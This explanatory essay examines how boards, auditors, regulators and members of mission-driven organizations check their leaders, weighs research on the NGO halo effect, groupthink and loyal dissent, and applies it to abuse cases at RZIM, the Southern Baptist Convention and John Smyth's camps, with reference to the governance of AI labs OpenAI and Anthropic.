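# How mission-driven organizations check their own leaders, and what AI labs founded on safety need

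## Who is supposed to check a leader when an organization exists for a cause?

A mission-driven organization is one whose members join and stay largely because they share its stated purpose, whatever its legal form. Familiar examples are churches, relief charities and campaign groups, but some companies also qualify, including OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of artificial intelligence (AI) whose founders said they wanted to build the technology safely. Like any other organization, a mission-driven one needs a way to find out when its leader is dishonest, abusive or mistaken, and a way to act on it. The law gives that job mainly to a board. In several well-documented cases, the board, or whoever stood in its place, knew of serious concerns and took no action against the leader.

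### The board and what it gets to hear

A board is the group legally responsible for an organization, with power to appoint and remove its chief executive. Companies call its members directors, and charities often call them trustees. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the board's direction. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018) describes a case in which stockholders of a private company signed a written consent dismissing its chief executive. A Delaware court held that the consent did not remove the executive, because only the board could hire and fire officers.

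Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can remove the chief executive. On a board of nine, three votes can be enough. Acting without a meeting requires the written consent of every director, so a chief executive who also sits on the board can force the others to meet and vote by withholding consent.

Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the organization or its purpose. *The essential trustee*, the Charity Commission's official guidance for England and Wales, sets out six duties for trustees: pursue the charity's purposes for the public benefit, obey its governing document and the law, act in its best interests, manage its resources responsibly, use reasonable care and skill, and keep it accountable. Trustees owe their loyalty to the charity, and the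 Commission tells them to avoid any position where their duty conflicts with "loyalty to any other person or body", which includes an admired founder.

Directors' fiduciary duty also includes keeping informed about the company, though Delaware's courts require effort more than success. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 case about the ice cream maker Blue Bell, the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to proceed because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The court wrote that a board "must make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to set up reasonable board-level monitoring, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) reports. Directors can also breach the duty by setting up a system and then consciously ignoring it. Beyond that they have wide discretion,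 and the Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's own officers. Who writes those reports matters a great deal, because much of what a board knows about a chief executive comes from that chief executive and the people who work for them.

Internal audit is meant to provide a check from inside the organization. The audit unit tests whether the organization's controls work and reports to the board, not to management. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the board authorizes the hiring and removal of the chief auditor and meets with that person without senior managers present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. But the auditor still depends partly on management. The Institute recommends that the chief auditor report to the chief executive for administrative purposes, reasoning that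 a senior position gives the auditor authority to challenge managers. Managers also take part in deciding the auditor's pay. The Institute lists signs that an audit unit has lost its independence: managers narrow the scope of an audit, withhold records, press for different findings, or leave the unit too little money to do its work. In an organization with no board or similar body, the Institute allows the head of the organization to count as the board, so the auditor reports to the person a board would have overseen.

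Outside auditors have a narrow task. *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025) requires them to seek reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole contain no material misstatement due to fraud. Managers and the board keep the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The standard comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are used in more than 130 jurisdictions. An organization's accounts can be accurate even if its chief executive harasses staff or dismisses a safety warning. One revision widens the auditor's task slightly by requiring auditors, for financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, to understand the organization's program for whistleblowers, insiders who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

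Such programs, and complaint channels generally, exist to inform superiors of things they cannot see directly but that people learn about each other by working together. The economists Fama and Jensen, in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), called this learning mutual monitoring and argued that a corporate board must be able to draw on it. They expected top managers, especially those on the board, to be safe from reprisals by other top managers, since in practice only the board could approve their dismissal. Very few people have that protection. A junior employee who reports the leader has no seat on the board and faces a greater risk of retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other harm for raising a concern.

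Regulators are the most distant of these sources. The Charity Commission can examine possible misconduct, and a trustee it removes for misconduct or mismanagement needs a waiver to serve as a trustee elsewhere. But a regulator learns about an organization largely from accounts and reports that the trustees are responsible for, unless someone inside writes to it.

### What changes when nobody owns the organization

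In an ordinary company, stockholders check the board and can vote directors out. If the managers do badly enough, an outsider can buy up the shares and replace the managers. Fama and Jensen describe the takeover market as an "external court of last resort". A nonprofit has no takeover market. The law forbids it to distribute profits to the people who control it, so nobody holds shares worth buying.

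In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann used that ban to explain why nonprofits exist. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a recent article in the Columbia Law Review, still describes his explanation as the leading economic theory. Hansmann called the underlying problem contract failure. A donor who pays for famine relief abroad never sees whether the food arrived, so an ordinary contract gives them little to enforce. A manager who cannot pocket the savings has less to gain by skimping, so the donor has some reason to trust a nonprofit over a business making the same promise.

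*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, disputes the theory. It concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that comparing a nonprofit manager's personal gains from cheating with a business manager's is the wrong method. Even if Hansmann is right, the ban on distributing profits weakens only the temptation of personal profit. A leader can still want power, admiration, a larger institution or victory for the cause by any means, and the ban also removes the owners who might have stepped in.

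Fama and Jensen asked what takes the owners' place. They split any decision into initiation (someone proposes it), ratification (someone approves it), implementation (someone carries it out) and monitoring (someone measures the results and sets rewards). They call initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. They argue that when the people managing decisions bear little of the financial consequences, an organization survives by giving decision control to somebody else. In a charity for the homeless, for example, the director proposes and builds a new shelter, while the board approves the plan and later checks what the shelter cost and whether people use it, but a director who dominates the board controls all four steps.

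By one account, nonprofit boards have adapted to the lack of owners. Few if any of their voting members are staff. The boards often choose their own successors, and their members are generally substantial donors who serve without pay, which assures other donors that somebody with a stake is paying attention. Universities also set fixed terms for presidents and deans, so an evaluation begins automatically when a term ends and no trustee has to demand it.

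Fama and Jensen argue from survival and give examples, but they do not measure how often such boards restrain anyone. Their theory is also about insiders who take donors' money. It does not fit well with a leader who takes nothing, fully believes in the mission and is steering it somewhere harmful, or with a trustee who gives generously because of that leader.

### Who can remove the leader

In local Protestant and Jewish congregations, Fama and Jensen observe, boards choose, monitor and evaluate the people who make the important decisions. In the Roman Catholic Church, parish councils only advise, while the clerical hierarchy places priests and controls the money. A parishioner who wants a priest removed therefore needs someone higher in the hierarchy to agree. Fama and Jensen found nothing in the papal system that seemed to limit the pope's discretion. They point to the terms on which priests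 serve as a partial substitute for lay control: vows of chastity and obedience, training with little value to another employer, and a lifetime guarantee of support. Those terms may well protect donations, but they also give a priest strong reasons not to report a superior.

A charity's trustees can normally dismiss its chief executive, but it is harder to say who can dismiss the trustees. In England and Wales, each charity's governing document sets the procedure for removing trustees, and general legal rules fill some of the gaps. Some charities have voting members who elect the board. Where sitting trustees choose their successors instead, a leader who has influenced enough appointments may end up being overseen by friends. The Charity Commission can appoint or remove trustees when the trustees or members are unable to do so. It does not expect trustees, almost all of whom are unpaid, to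 be perfect, and the law generally protects those who acted honestly and reasonably.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its chief executive answers to the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove the directors with or without cause, as in any other Delaware company. The purpose gives no one else the power to remove the directors or the chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public purpose, but this requirement does not create a duty to the purpose's intended beneficiaries. A balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. The company must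 report on its purpose to shareholders at least every two years, and to the public only if its charter or bylaws require it.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is about $2 billion. If that company listed on a stock market, the minimum would fall to $2 million.

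A nonprofit or a trust can also control a company by choosing its directors. Delaware law lets a company's charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A body holding such shares can choose and replace directors without owning most of the company. OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust both have powers to select directors. If a board is reluctant to remove the chief executive, the controlling body can replace directors, and the new directors can then dismiss the executive. This lets overseers without a financial stake prevail over investors, but the nonprofit's difficulty remains, since somebody must still choose, and if necessary remove, the people who run the nonprofit or the trust.

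### Four steps, and a caution about the cases

In each of these forms, a check on a leader works only if someone notices the problem, someone with power over the leader then hears of it, and that person investigates and then acts. Colleagues are usually best placed to notice, and auditors can help where money is involved. A complaint channel helps reports reach someone with power over the leader, and internal audit or an outside investigator can do much of the investigating. The board, or whoever stands above it, is responsible for acting.

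Each step depends on the one before, so the whole sequence can fail often even when each step usually works. If each of four steps worked four times in five, independently of the others, the full sequence would succeed only about two times in five (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how an organization with a good hotline and mostly diligent directors could still keep a leader it should have removed. The right fix also depends on which step failed. A second hotline doesn't help if the board has already heard the complaint and declined to look into it, and additional reporting routes tend to end at the same few directors.

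Most of the detailed evidence on this question comes from organizations that failed badly enough to attract journalists, courts or official inquiries, including most of the churches, charities and companies discussed below. These cases can show how a check breaks and at which step, but not how often, because there is no matching record of organizations where a complaint reached the board, the board investigated, and the leader left without a scandal. The cases also can't establish by themselves that a shared cause makes failure more likely. Checks can be missing at ordinary businesses too. For example, Blue Bell's directors allegedly had no system for monitoring whether the company's ice cream was safe to eat.

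## Why would shared belief weaken the checks on a leader?

Isabel de Bruin Cardoso spent about 15 years working for charities, UN bodies and governments, largely on ethics and the prevention of abuse. The organizations typically had safeguards that an auditor could check. But in *The NGO Halo effect*, she recalls that those safeguards did not always prevent abuse, detect it or lead to a response. In 2019 she began a doctorate to find out why, and concluded that people in charities think too well of their organization to use the safeguards properly. Older research on workplace misconduct, moral licensing and groupthink suggests other ways belief could protect a leader, though some of that research has held up badly. A serious counterargument is that committed members are the most likely to object.

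### The NGO halo effect

The nongovernmental organizations (NGOs) in this research are mostly charities. The NGO halo effect is the hypothesis that glorifying an NGO's mission, morals and people leads its members to justify or overlook misconduct. *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness* (2024) derives it from two ideas in social psychology. According to social identity theory, people base part of their identity on the groups they belong to. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people often relieve by playing one of them down. Suppose someone thinks of herself as a good person partly because of where she works, and then hears that the director bullies staff. She can decide that her workplace is worse than she thought, or she can decide that the report is exaggerated, which is easier on her self-image.

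The theory has three mechanisms. Moral justification means putting the mission ahead of everything else and excusing misconduct that serves it. A manager might inflate the results reported to a donor, or bury a complaint because a scandal would cost the charity money it needs for its work. Moral superiority means ranking the organization's own morals above the law or ordinary social norms. Individuals can do this too, if they come to believe their own goodness exempts them from rules. Moral naivety means assuming that everyone in the organization is good, and therefore failing to write or enforce the rules needed to catch those who aren't.

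These would interrupt different steps in the sequence of noticing, hearing, investigating and acting. A naive colleague doesn't notice the problem or doesn't believe it. A board that uses moral justification may know everything and still decide that exposing the leader would do more harm than the leader does. A leader who feels superior to outside rules has less reason to fear a regulator.

To test the theory, de Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues interviewed 34 charity staff and volunteers from around the world for *How Moral Goodness Drives Unethical Behavior* (2023). They collected 151 cases of unethical behavior, of 17 types, and related 139 of them (92%) to the halo effect. Moral naivety accounted for 45% of all cases, moral superiority for 25% and moral justification for 22%. Some interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels". Corrupt recruitment, such as favoritism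 and nepotism, came up in 47% of the interviews, more than any other type.

The 92% is much weaker evidence than it looks. De Bruin Cardoso developed the three mechanisms first, and the researchers behind the theory then judged which cases fitted them. The categories are also broad. Almost any misconduct that goes unpunished involves somebody who made an excuse, thought the rules were for other people or trusted the wrong person. Nepotism, for example, can be common in a bank or a family firm without any halo. A stronger test would include interviews from ordinary companies and coders who did not know which kind of organization each case came from. The percentages also describe only the cases that 34 people chose to recount, so they don't measure how common each kind is. The interviews can show that people inside charities describe misconduct and its excuses in these terms, and that some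 charities had ethics rules that nobody enforced. The researchers accept that the sample is small and that they cannot conclude the halo was the sole or main cause.

Rotterdam School of Management's *New research reveals how charities’ moral goodness is associated with their unethical behaviour* describes a 2023 survey of 256 employees of various charities. They strongly believed that their cause was "sacred" and "extraordinarily important", and they strongly supported achieving the mission by any means necessary. That support is striking, but it is easy to express in a survey and doesn't show how the same employees would handle a complaint against their director.

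De Bruin Cardoso also built a questionnaire to measure the halo and tested it in two studies with 804 participants in total. People with a stronger halo reported more unethical behavior, an effect that ERIM's *PhD Defence Isabel de Bruin Cardoso* describes as moderate. De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, in *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices*, found the link for idealized missions, moral superiority and blind trust in colleagues. The causation could run in either direction. Someone who has already acted unethically for a charity has a motive to think it especially noble, as dissonance theory would predict. The surveys also compare people within the charity world, so they can suggest that charities with a stronger halo are at greater risk than other charities, but not that charities are at greater risk than businesses.

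### Misconduct for the employer's sake

In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, organizational psychologists Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied unethical acts in ordinary workplaces that could benefit the employer, such as lying to customers or shredding documents. They called these acts unethical pro-organizational behavior and expected more of them from employees who identified strongly with their organization. In two field studies, strong identification predicted such behavior only among people who also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that employees should return an employer's favors. BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love* reports that the researchers were surprised that believing in the company's mission was not enough by itself.

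If that finding carries over to charities and churches, part of the danger is gratitude. When a founder has recruited most of the trustees, promoted most of the managers and stood by them in hard times, many of them feel indebted to the founder. They could protect the founder without being especially devoted to the cause.

Later research found a small direct link between identification and unethical behavior on an organization's behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) pooled 31 samples covering 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of 0.19, which means identification could account for less than 4% of the variation between people (0.19 squared). *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)* (Luan, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined 67 samples and also found more of this behavior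 among people who identified with their supervisor and among people whose leaders behaved that way.

Misconduct meant to help an organization may also be self-interested. Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, compared traits and attitudes that reflect a wish to help the employer with those that reflect a wish to help oneself. The average correlation with misconduct was 0.09 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. Steele and colleagues therefore favor self-interest as the better explanation, but allow that both motives play a part. So when a deputy hides a leader's conduct "for the mission", it is reasonable to ask what the deputy stood to lose. This research is relevant to the staff below the chief executive, who decide what the board hears, but none of it measures a board's willingness to discipline the chief executive.

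### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad afterwards. If this effect were reliable, a leader who gave up a comfortable career to fight poverty might feel entitled to a few liberties, and colleagues might feel that the leader had earned them.

The idea became prominent in 2001, when the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that participants given a chance to reject prejudiced statements then expressed more discriminatory preferences in a hypothetical hiring decision than the comparison groups did. The original effect was large, at 0.87 standard deviations, but a replication across many laboratories found one of 0.15 (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*). Two early meta-analyses put the average effect across published and unpublished studies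 at about 0.3, but they left out experiments whose researchers had not predicted licensing. A later reanalysis that corrected for publication bias suggested that the true average might be zero.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach and reran studies drawn at random from the literature. They ran the replications online, with samples 2.5 times the original size and preregistered methods and analyses. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing, but only 8% did in the replications. Another 20% showed the opposite, moral consistency, in which one good act leads to more, and 72% showed no effect. The typical original study was so small that it had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size the replications found.

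A version of moral licensing based on reputation may still hold up. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and compared those in which somebody was watching with those in which nobody was. After correcting for publication bias, it found an effect of 0.51 standard deviations among people who were observed and none (−0.01) among people who were not. That could explain why so many online replications failed. It would also fit a celebrated charity leader, whose good works are public and whose admirers are ready to interpret the next act kindly. But these experiments typically measure things like a small donation or an imaginary hiring choice, which are very different from years of misconduct by a chief executive. The evidence for moral licensing is at present too weak for it to be a large part of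 the explanation.

### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis first outlined his theory of groupthink in 1971, defining it as a drive for agreement so strong that a group stops examining its own decisions. He developed the theory from American policy disasters, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and contrasted them with decisions he thought were made well, such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He thought groupthink required a close-knit group, and was more likely when the group was isolated from outside opinion, had a leader who pushed a preferred option, lacked a methodical way of reaching decisions, had members with similar backgrounds and ideology, or was under stress. The symptoms he listed include a belief in the group's inherent morality, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, and "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the others.

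A board whose members share a belief and are under attack from outside seems especially prone to groupthink. Researchers have studied groupthink in at least one nonprofit board. Hensley and Griffin examined the decision by Kent State University's trustees to build a gymnasium annex on the site of an informal memorial to the 1970 shootings there, and found all seven of the groupthink conditions they looked for.

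The theory as a whole, however, has done poorly in tests. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in an experiment in which participants role-played a decision. Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink* that two held and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Janis's theory conflicts most with the evidence on close-knit groups. Aldag cites work in which cohesion was associated with less self-censorship and more dissent, perhaps because people who feel secure with one another are more willing to argue.

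Some of the other conditions have more support. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews a reanalysis of ten historical cases by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who found that the drive for agreement was strongly linked to structural and procedural faults but only weakly to cohesion. Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's own cases and concluded that the best predictors of groupthink were isolation, a leader who promotes a favored option, and similarity among members. A study of the jury in the trial of the carmaker John DeLorean also suggests that procedure matters. The jury met five of Janis's conditions but avoided groupthink, which the researchers credited mainly to its methodical procedure.

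McCauley also noticed that group members can stay silent for two different reasons. In four of the six decisions he classed as groupthink, members came to agree. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam, they went along in public while doubting in private. Bertram Raven's study of President Nixon's circle during Watergate found something similar. The men had little affection for one another, but they were loyal to Nixon and badly wanted to belong. A board like this may contain enough doubters to remove the chief executive, each waiting for someone else to start, while a board of sincere believers has no doubters to act.

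### Recruitment by belief

De Bruin Cardoso argues that people who work or volunteer for charities carefully choose ones that match their own beliefs. Charities presumably also choose people who share their beliefs, since few hire a campaigner who doesn't believe in the campaign. Members who lose faith can leave, and a board that picks its own successors can pass over people who seem unsympathetic. The organization therefore has fewer doubters, even if no one silences them.

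A small difference in who joins can have a large effect on a board. Suppose one in five people would tend to question a particular leader, and a board of nine is drawn from them at random. The chance that at least two members are skeptical, so that one can second the other, is about 56%. If selection reduces the share of skeptics to one in twenty, the chance falls to about 7%. These numbers are invented, and the directors in the example decide independently, unlike real ones, but the fall would be steep under most reasonable assumptions.

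The direct evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. Similarity among members was one of McCauley's better predictors, but he studied only eight government decisions. The reasoning also has a gap, because recruitment by belief selects people who believe in the cause, not necessarily in the person who runs it. A devout Catholic, for example, can think a bishop unfit. Shared belief protects a leader only if members equate the leader with the cause, as they may with a charismatic founder, or if the leader has enough say over appointments to select for personal loyalty as well. Otherwise, the same recruitment could fill an organization with people who take its purpose more seriously than its chief executive does.

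### Why commitment could strengthen the checks

That last possibility is close to what the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008 in his normative conflict model. It is well established that people who identify strongly with a group usually conform to its norms. Packer argued that this reverses when they come to see a norm as harmful to the group. Weakly attached members then drift away, which he calls disengagement, while strongly attached members stay and try to change the norm, which he calls dissent. They accept the personal consequences of objecting because they care what becomes of the group.

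If Packer is right, a mission-driven organization is better placed than an ordinary firm to check its leader. Every member can judge the leader against the organization's stated purpose and has a reason to fight when the leader falls short. An employee who is there only for the salary has less reason to risk a fight and can find another job.

The model has some support. *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reported four studies in line with it. *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance* (Gutworth, 2013), a study of employees, found that emotional commitment affected whether a conflict with workplace norms led to constructive or destructive rule-breaking. A larger body of research covers speaking up at work, which organizational psychologists call "voice". *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies,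 found that employees who identified more with their organization spoke up more.

Failures at companies with no shared cause support this side of the argument. Researchers have found signs of groupthink in Ford's decision to launch the Edsel, in price-fixing by electrical manufacturers, and in misconduct at the food company Beech-Nut and the financial firms E. F. Hutton and Salomon Brothers. In any organization, the chief executive can control what the board hears, influence who sits on it and decide whose career prospers. This might be enough to explain the failures of charities and churches too. People who favor the shared-cause explanation sometimes define it too loosely to test. John Bingham, one of Umphress's co-authors, called the energy company Enron "high-mission, strong-values". If Enron counts as mission-driven, it is hard to think of a failed company that couldn't be described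 that way in hindsight.

But the dissent Packer describes has limits. In Packer and Chasteen's experiments, strongly attached members became willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm them as individuals. When a leader harasses an assistant, the first harm is to a person, and the damage to the cause may seem remote or may seem to come from the complaint. The research on voice is also limited because it covers ideas for making the organization work better. An employee who freely suggests a better filing system may still keep quiet about the director.

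Members who dissent out of loyalty may still be seen as disloyal. Loustau and Young (2026), in *Redefining Loyalty*, surveyed 89 Republicans who supported the Democrat Kamala Harris in the 2024 American presidential election and 340 who supported Donald Trump. The Harris supporters saw themselves as more loyal to their party, and more typical of it, than the Trump supporters judged them to be. The researchers estimated the Trump supporters' feelings toward them at about −52 on a scale from −100 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A complaint to the board is a much milder form of dissent than voting for the rival party, but it can also look like help for the other side, especially if journalists or hostile campaigners are already making the same accusation. *Social Identity and Dissent*, a set of experiments with left- and right-leaning Israelis, found that people who identified strongly with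 their camp were particularly harsh on deviations that matched the other camp's norms.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Packer's model describes what devoted members do once they see that the group is harming itself, while the halo hypothesis concerns whether they see it. Devotion could make people slow to conclude that their leader is doing damage, but unusually determined once they do. It could also affect people differently, so that committed staff complain while committed trustees, who hear about the problem second-hand and have to consider the organization's reputation, explain the complaint away.

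The best test would compare how often similar boards at charities and companies investigate serious complaints against their chief executives. Without such records, the evidence has to come from the details of individual cases.

It matters who complained and what they complained about. If the halo dominates, the early complaints should come from newcomers, outsiders and people with little attachment to the cause, while long-serving believers defend the leader. Packer's model predicts that believers will be prominent among the complainants and will object in the mission's name. But if members protest loudly over a change in doctrine or strategy and stay quiet about the mistreatment of individuals, the organization would fit Packer's model and its leader could still do a great deal of harm.

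The reasons that trustees and managers gave at the time are also useful, where minutes or letters record them. If a board wrote about protecting the mission, its reasoning at least fits the halo hypothesis. The hypothesis isn't needed to explain why a board failed to act if it never received the complaint or feared the leader's power over its members' jobs. But people protecting themselves can also invoke the cause, as the research on self-interest suggests, so a stated reason is stronger evidence when the person who gave it had little to gain. A salaried deputy who defends the leader may simply want to stay employed. There is much stronger evidence that belief weakened the check when a trustee with no money or career at stake reads a credible complaint and still cannot believe it.

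## Why did religious organizations fail to act on what they knew about their leaders?

In three Protestant organizations, people with some power to intervene knew of serious accusations for years before anyone stopped the abuse. Investigators later published what those people knew, drawing in two cases on private letters and emails. Each organization failed at a different step in the sequence of noticing, hearing, investigating and acting. The directors of an American ministry heard an accusation against its founder and did not believe it. Many Southern Baptist trustees never heard the accusations because senior staff withheld them. In England, a group of clergymen and lay evangelicals learned that John Smyth, a prominent barrister, was beating boys and young men. They investigated, believed the victims, and kept the abuse secret.

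### A board that trusted its founder

Ravi Zacharias was among the best-known defenders of Christianity in the English-speaking world. His organization, Ravi Zacharias International Ministries (RZIM), had nearly 300 staff and worked in 15 countries. In 2017 a Canadian woman, Lori Anne Thompson, accused him of drawing her into sending him sexual pictures. He denied any inappropriate behavior and sued her and her husband. The two sides settled that year and signed a confidentiality agreement, which kept the Thompsons from answering him in public.

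RZIM's board knew of the accusation and could have ordered an outside inquiry, but it didn't do so until the autumn of 2020, some months after Zacharias died. By then Christianity Today had published accusations by three women who worked at spas he co-owned. The Banner's *Investigation Concludes Ravi Zacharias Was Guilty of Sexual Misconduct* (2021) reports that the ministry first responded that the women's claims did not "in any way comport with the man we knew for decades". In effect, people at the ministry treated never having seen Zacharias misbehave as evidence against the women who said they had.

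The board then hired Miller & Martin, an Atlanta law firm, which reported in February 2021. The firm found significant evidence of sexual misconduct by Zacharias with massage therapists, and more than 200 photographs of younger women on his devices. The investigators spoke only to the people they thought most likely to know something, and warned that there were probably other cases. They did not have enough data to fully assess the Thompsons' case.

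Some staff had asked questions earlier. The Washington Post's *Evangelist Ravi Zacharias engaged in sexual misconduct, report says* (2021) describes a response in which the board apologized to employees who had questioned Zacharias and been rebuffed or punished, and to the Thompsons for years of slander. Ruth Malhotra (2021), who worked at the headquarters, wrote to the board's chairman a few days before the report came out. She thanked him for contacting her after the investigators' interim findings in December, three years after the Thompsons' accusation, and for his wish "to hear and consider different perspectives".

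Zacharias hid a good deal, so the board's failure was partly a failure to notice. But the board had an accuser's name in 2017 and did not investigate. It later wrote that staff, donors and the public had trusted it to hold Zacharias accountable, "and in this we have failed." Fear of Zacharias cannot explain the 2020 denial, since he was dead. Loyalty and self-interest are harder to separate as motives, because the organization bore his name, his eldest daughter was its chief executive, and his reputation presumably brought in much of its money.

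### Trustees whose staff kept a list

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has no bishops. Its churches govern themselves and send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting. Between meetings, an Executive Committee runs the Convention's affairs. The committee's 86 trustees meet three times a year, and its staff of about 30 make many of the decisions.

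For almost two decades, survivors of abuse and their supporters reported abusive ministers to the Southern Baptist Convention's Executive Committee in writing, by phone and at its meetings. Guidepost Solutions' *Report of the Independent Investigation* (2022) found that a few senior staff and outside lawyers controlled the response and did not pass the reports on to the trustees. The central figure was Augie Boto, who became general counsel in 2004 and later interim president. From 2007, a member of Boto's staff kept a list of accused ministers. It held 585 names by August 2018, according to The Baptist Record, and eventually 703, of whom the staff believed 409 had belonged to Southern Baptist churches at some point. Guidepost Solutions found no sign that anyone used the list to check whether these men were still in positions of power. When its investigators checked, nine people on the list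 still appeared to be in ministry or connected to it, two of them at Southern Baptist churches.

The Committee cited church autonomy as its reason for not acting. Each church chooses its own pastor, and the Convention cannot dismiss one. This limited what the Convention could do, but it could still have warned churches about men whom courts had already convicted. In 2007 someone proposed a database of accused abusers, and the Committee rejected it the next year, citing autonomy. The Convention's outside lawyers had already sent Boto a memo on how to build such a database without violating Baptist principles of government.

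Fear of lawsuits explains more. One of the lawyers advised staff not to ask for details of reported abuse, in case the Committee took on a legal duty to act by asking. In 2019 Boto wrote that the staff might publish the list but would "have to really examine the potential liabilities". *Bombshell 400-page report finds Southern Baptist leaders routinely silenced sexual abuse survivors* (Downen and Tedesco, 2022) reports that leaders dismissed reforms they privately said could protect children, because victims might later sue.

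Boto also explained the complaints in religious terms. In an internal email, he called the attention to sexual abuse "a satanic scheme to completely distract us from evangelism". This is close to what de Bruin Cardoso calls moral justification. Boto's belief may have made it easier to dismiss the survivors, but a cautious lawyer at a secular firm might have recommended the same policy.

People who did speak up suffered for it. In 2019 Jennifer Lyell, a senior executive at a Southern Baptist body, agreed to describe publicly how a former seminary professor had abused her. Baptist Press, the news service of the Southern Baptist Convention's Executive Committee, altered her account so that it seemed to describe a consensual affair. Readers called her an adulterer, and Baptist Press took seven months to retract the story.

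Many of the 175 current and former trustees whom the investigators interviewed had not known about the reports or the lawsuits. They complained that they had too little time and material to follow the Committee's business. Trustees have a motive to claim ignorance afterwards, and ignorance does not excuse all of them, since a few criticized the Convention's president in 2019 for naming churches that had appeared in a newspaper investigation of abuse. But Baptist Press' *List of alleged, convicted sexual abusers released by SBC Executive Committee* (2022) also says the board did not know about the list. Communication failed mainly at the second step, between the staff who heard the reports and the trustees who could have acted on them.

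The messengers, who elect the trustees, finally forced an investigation in June 2021, two years after the newspaper series. They voted overwhelmingly for one that the Committee would not control, although its president had tried to prevent the motion. These were devout Southern Baptists overruling their own officials, which fits Packer's account of loyal dissent.

### Believing the victims and keeping the secret

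Smyth was a lay preacher in the Church of England and chaired the Iwerne Trust, which backed Christian holiday camps for boys from leading private schools. He persuaded some of the boys and young men that beatings would atone for their sins, and caned them in a garden shed until they bled. *Independent Learning Lessons Review* (Makin, 2024) counts between 26 and 30 victims in Britain and at least 115 in three countries.

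In early 1982 one victim, dreading his next beating, wrote under a false name to Smyth and to David Fletcher, a clergyman who helped lead the camps, and threatened to go to the police and the press. When the letters seemed to change nothing, he tried to kill himself. Another clergyman, Mark Ruston, then interviewed 13 victims and sent a report to seven people on 6 March. He noted that the beatings were "technically all criminal offences". People close to Smyth had learned of the abuse and investigated it within about a month.

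The recipients did not go to the police. They met at a London club and decided that Smyth should leave the camps, stay away from the young men and seek professional help. Makin notes that the record of their decisions contains no reference to the victims' welfare. One of them called Smyth's acceptance of these terms the "price of our silence". They took Smyth's own advice on how to proceed. He argued over the conditions for months, signed an undertaking in October, and went on seeing victims.

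The group's stated reason was to protect the young men, whose parents supposedly wanted no publicity. Makin found that the group had consulted only three or four sets of parents, one of whom favored telling the authorities. Nobody asked the victims, who were adults by then but are referred to as "boys" in the letters. The same letters show concern for the reputations of the camps, of conservative evangelicalism and of the people involved. Almost four decades later, Fletcher told the reviewers that he had expected publicity to do "the work of God immense damage".

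A few people pushed back. The head of Scripture Union, an evangelical charity linked to the camps, wanted the headmaster of Winchester College, where Smyth had found many of his victims, to know. Others passed on private warnings. But secrecy had become so normal that a man who had told five people about Smyth's "secret activities" later apologized to Smyth for telling them.

Smyth moved to Zimbabwe in 1984 and set up new camps, where he abused more boys. A 16-year-old, Guide Nyachuru, died at one of them in circumstances Makin calls suspicious. In 1989 every member of the British board that supported Smyth's work resigned over the physical punishment and nudity at the camps. The trustees gave something up by resigning and were probably sincere, but they did not report him to the police, and other supporters went on paying for his work. Packer would call this disengagement, and it removed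 the people who had seen the problem from the organization.

### Everyone had told someone

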